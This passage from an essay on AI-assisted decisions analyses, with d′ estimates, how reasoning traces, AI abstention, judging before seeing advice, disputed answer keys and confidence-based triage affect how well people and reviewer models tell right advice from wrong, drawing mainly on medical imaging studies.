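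The reviewer models rejected 99.3% of the bad recommendations when shown no trace and 100% when shown the most detailed one. But as the trace became more detailed, some also rejected more good recommendations. Wrongful rejections rose from 58% to 96% in the most affected model, while the two most advanced models hardly changed. Many of the wrongful rejections came from models that failed to identify which restaurant a customer review was about. Labelling the reviews reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

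Chen and colleagues conclude that traces moved the threshold towards rejection and left error detection intact. I am less sure that d′ held steady for the most affected model. If that model caught errors at the same rate throughout, its d′ fell by about 1.5, because it came to reject good recommendations almost as often as bad ones. A constant d′ would have required its detection rate to rise from, say, 99% to 99.995%, a change too small for an experiment of this size to detect. It is also unclear whether people would react as the models did. The freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues became more confident when they had more claims to look up.

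### AI that sometimes withholds advice

If an AI's confidence is informative, developers can use it to decide when the AI should give no advice. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of AI that answers questions about medical images, recommends this for systems that advise doctors. Every suggestion takes time to verify, and a wrong one made with high confidence may bias the doctor.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to an AI that sometimes withholds advice. In an experiment from October 2026, 455 people recruited online made eight personal finance decisions, each with two good options and several poor ones. One group received advice every time. The other group saw "No advice available" on two decisions in the middle of the series. On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone to choose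 a good option other than the one they had picked.

| | Accepted advice after constant advice | Accepted advice after some withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts accepted more advice from an AI that had sometimes withheld it than from one that always gave it. They also reported less mental effort when advice had sometimes been withheld, and the researchers think constant advice had tired the other experts. Before any advice was withheld, self-rated experts in both groups accepted it about equally often when their first choice was poor. Later, the rate fell from 57% to 41% in the constant-advice group and rose slightly, from 61% to 67%, in the other group. Among people who didn't consider themselves experts, the small drop could be due to chance. Expertise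 was only self-rated, and people's actual performance on the decisions didn't predict their response.

Here too, all the advice was right, and the AI withheld it at random rather than when it was unsure. The researchers chose this design to isolate people's reaction to the silence itself, so the experiment measures willingness to accept advice and can't measure d′. The closest it comes is comparing people whose first choice was poor, who gained by switching, with people whose first choice was already good, who gained nothing. Acceptance among self-rated experts seemed to rise in both cases, and the difference between the two increases was well within chance, which is much the same pattern that a lower threshold for accepting advice would produce.

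An AI that withheld its least confident advice would also make its remaining errors harder to spot. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and 8 of its 10 errors fall among the 20 cases where its confidence is low. If it withholds advice on those 20, its remaining advice is right in 78 of 80 cases, or 97.5%. The radiologist sees two wrong suggestions instead of ten, which is good for patients. But if she is right 80% of the time and her errors are independent of the AI's, the chance that the AI is wrong when they disagree falls from 31% to about 9%. Low confidence can't alert her to the last two errors either, because the AI made them with high confidence.

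### Judging first

A radiologist who records her answer before seeing the AI's can't have copied it. If anchoring lowers discrimination by changing what she sees in the image, judging first should protect her first answer. The effect on her final answer is less clear. She may weigh the advice against her own reading, or she may defend that reading because she has committed to it, which would raise her threshold for accepting advice without helping her tell right advice from wrong.

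The Milan mammography experiment compared both orders. Planted errors misled radiologists slightly less often when they judged before seeing the AI's advice (61 of 180 readings) than when they saw the advice first (65 of 180). But the 65 may include mistakes the radiologists would have made alone, while the 61 exclude such mistakes, and adding them to the 61 could erase the advantage. The difference also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, if the readings are treated as independent.

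Each study that allows an estimate of d′ used only one reading order. In some, specialists revised an answer they had already given. In others, they judged each case alone and then, weeks later, judged it afresh with the AI's answer in view.

| Arrangement | Specialists | Estimated d′ in disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Revised an earlier answer | German dermatologists | 0.18 |
| Revised an earlier answer | Student radiographers | 0.25 |
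| Revised an earlier answer | Qualified radiographers | 1.0 |
| Judged afresh with the AI's answer | Endoscopists | 0.8 to 1 |
| Judged afresh with the AI's answer | Radiologists reading children's fractures | Probably below 1.6 |

If anything, seeing the AI's answer at once looks better than judging first on these figures. This is weak evidence, because corrections made without the AI's help inflate the estimates for people who judged afresh, and the accuracy gaps differed widely. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that judging first is enough to make specialists good judges of advice.

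Better data may already exist from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which some radiologists saw the AI's output only after a first reading and others saw it immediately. But according to Martin, the public dataset doesn't identify who was in which group. In Britain, the EDITH trial began recruiting in November 2026 and plans to invite nearly 700,000 women for breast screening. According to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, the AI will grade mammograms before specialists review them in one group and afterwards in another. The trial has no results yet, but if it records what readers thought before they saw the AI's grade, the second group could provide far more unaided judgements than any laboratory study has.

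Even a complete record of first and final answers can mislead if the answer key is doubtful. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. In the AI session, they answered and rated their confidence before they saw the AI's answer, its confidence and a heatmap. Against the labels from the public archive that supplied the images, they scored 60.4% in the session without AI and 65.3% with it. But a radiologist and two trainees who regraded the images judged 23 of them too borderline to call. On the other 27, the students scored 78.4% without AI and 80.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

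The AI had learned from the same archive's labels, so it could have learned their mistakes. Suppose a student notices early arthritis that both the AI and the label miss. If she overrides the AI, the researchers will count her as rejecting right advice, which lowers her d′. If she gives in, they will count her as accepting right advice, which raises it. Baltay and colleagues don't claim that the new grades are the truth, and the three graders agreed only modestly before discussion. The same problem arises wherever specialists are scored against other specialists' opinions.

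### When the AI's confidence does the work

Of these aids, informative confidence scores are the most likely to raise discrimination. Suppose the AI that is right in 90 of 100 cases and unsure about 20 now shows all its answers with its confidence. A radiologist goes by this confidence alone, keeping her own answer in those 20 cases and accepting the AI's in the other 80. If she errs equally often in both groups, she will accept about 87% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice when she and the AI disagree. Her d′ is then 1.95, higher than that of any specialist in the table above.

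A simple program could apply the same rule. In the 80 confident cases, she relies on the AI's assessment of itself, so the two errors among them end up in her reports. If she had her own evidence about which advice was wrong, she could catch some of these too. A hospital could check whether she has such evidence by calculating d′ separately for cases with similar AI confidence. Someone who follows only the confidence score would perform at chance within each group, even if her overall d′ were high.

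This matters most when an AI misses something without any sign of uncertainty, because nothing then prompts the reader to be suspicious. The British screening readers overlooked many more cancers when the AI had failed to mark them, and AuntMinnie reports that they also spent less time looking at those cancers.

One screening proposal uses the AI's confidence to decide which examinations radiologists read. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the AI was certain about 38% of examinations and read those alone, while radiologists double-read the rest. The AI was better at detecting cancer when it was certain, with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.87 when it was uncertain. The combined system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.7 for the usual double reading. If radiologists would accept every confident answer anyway, little is lost by not having them read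 those examinations.

AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a 52-year-old woman in the study whose mammogram the AI would have cleared, with a prediction that counted as certain. The first radiologist also saw nothing suspicious. The second radiologist did see something suspicious, and a further review upheld that reading. The woman had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer.
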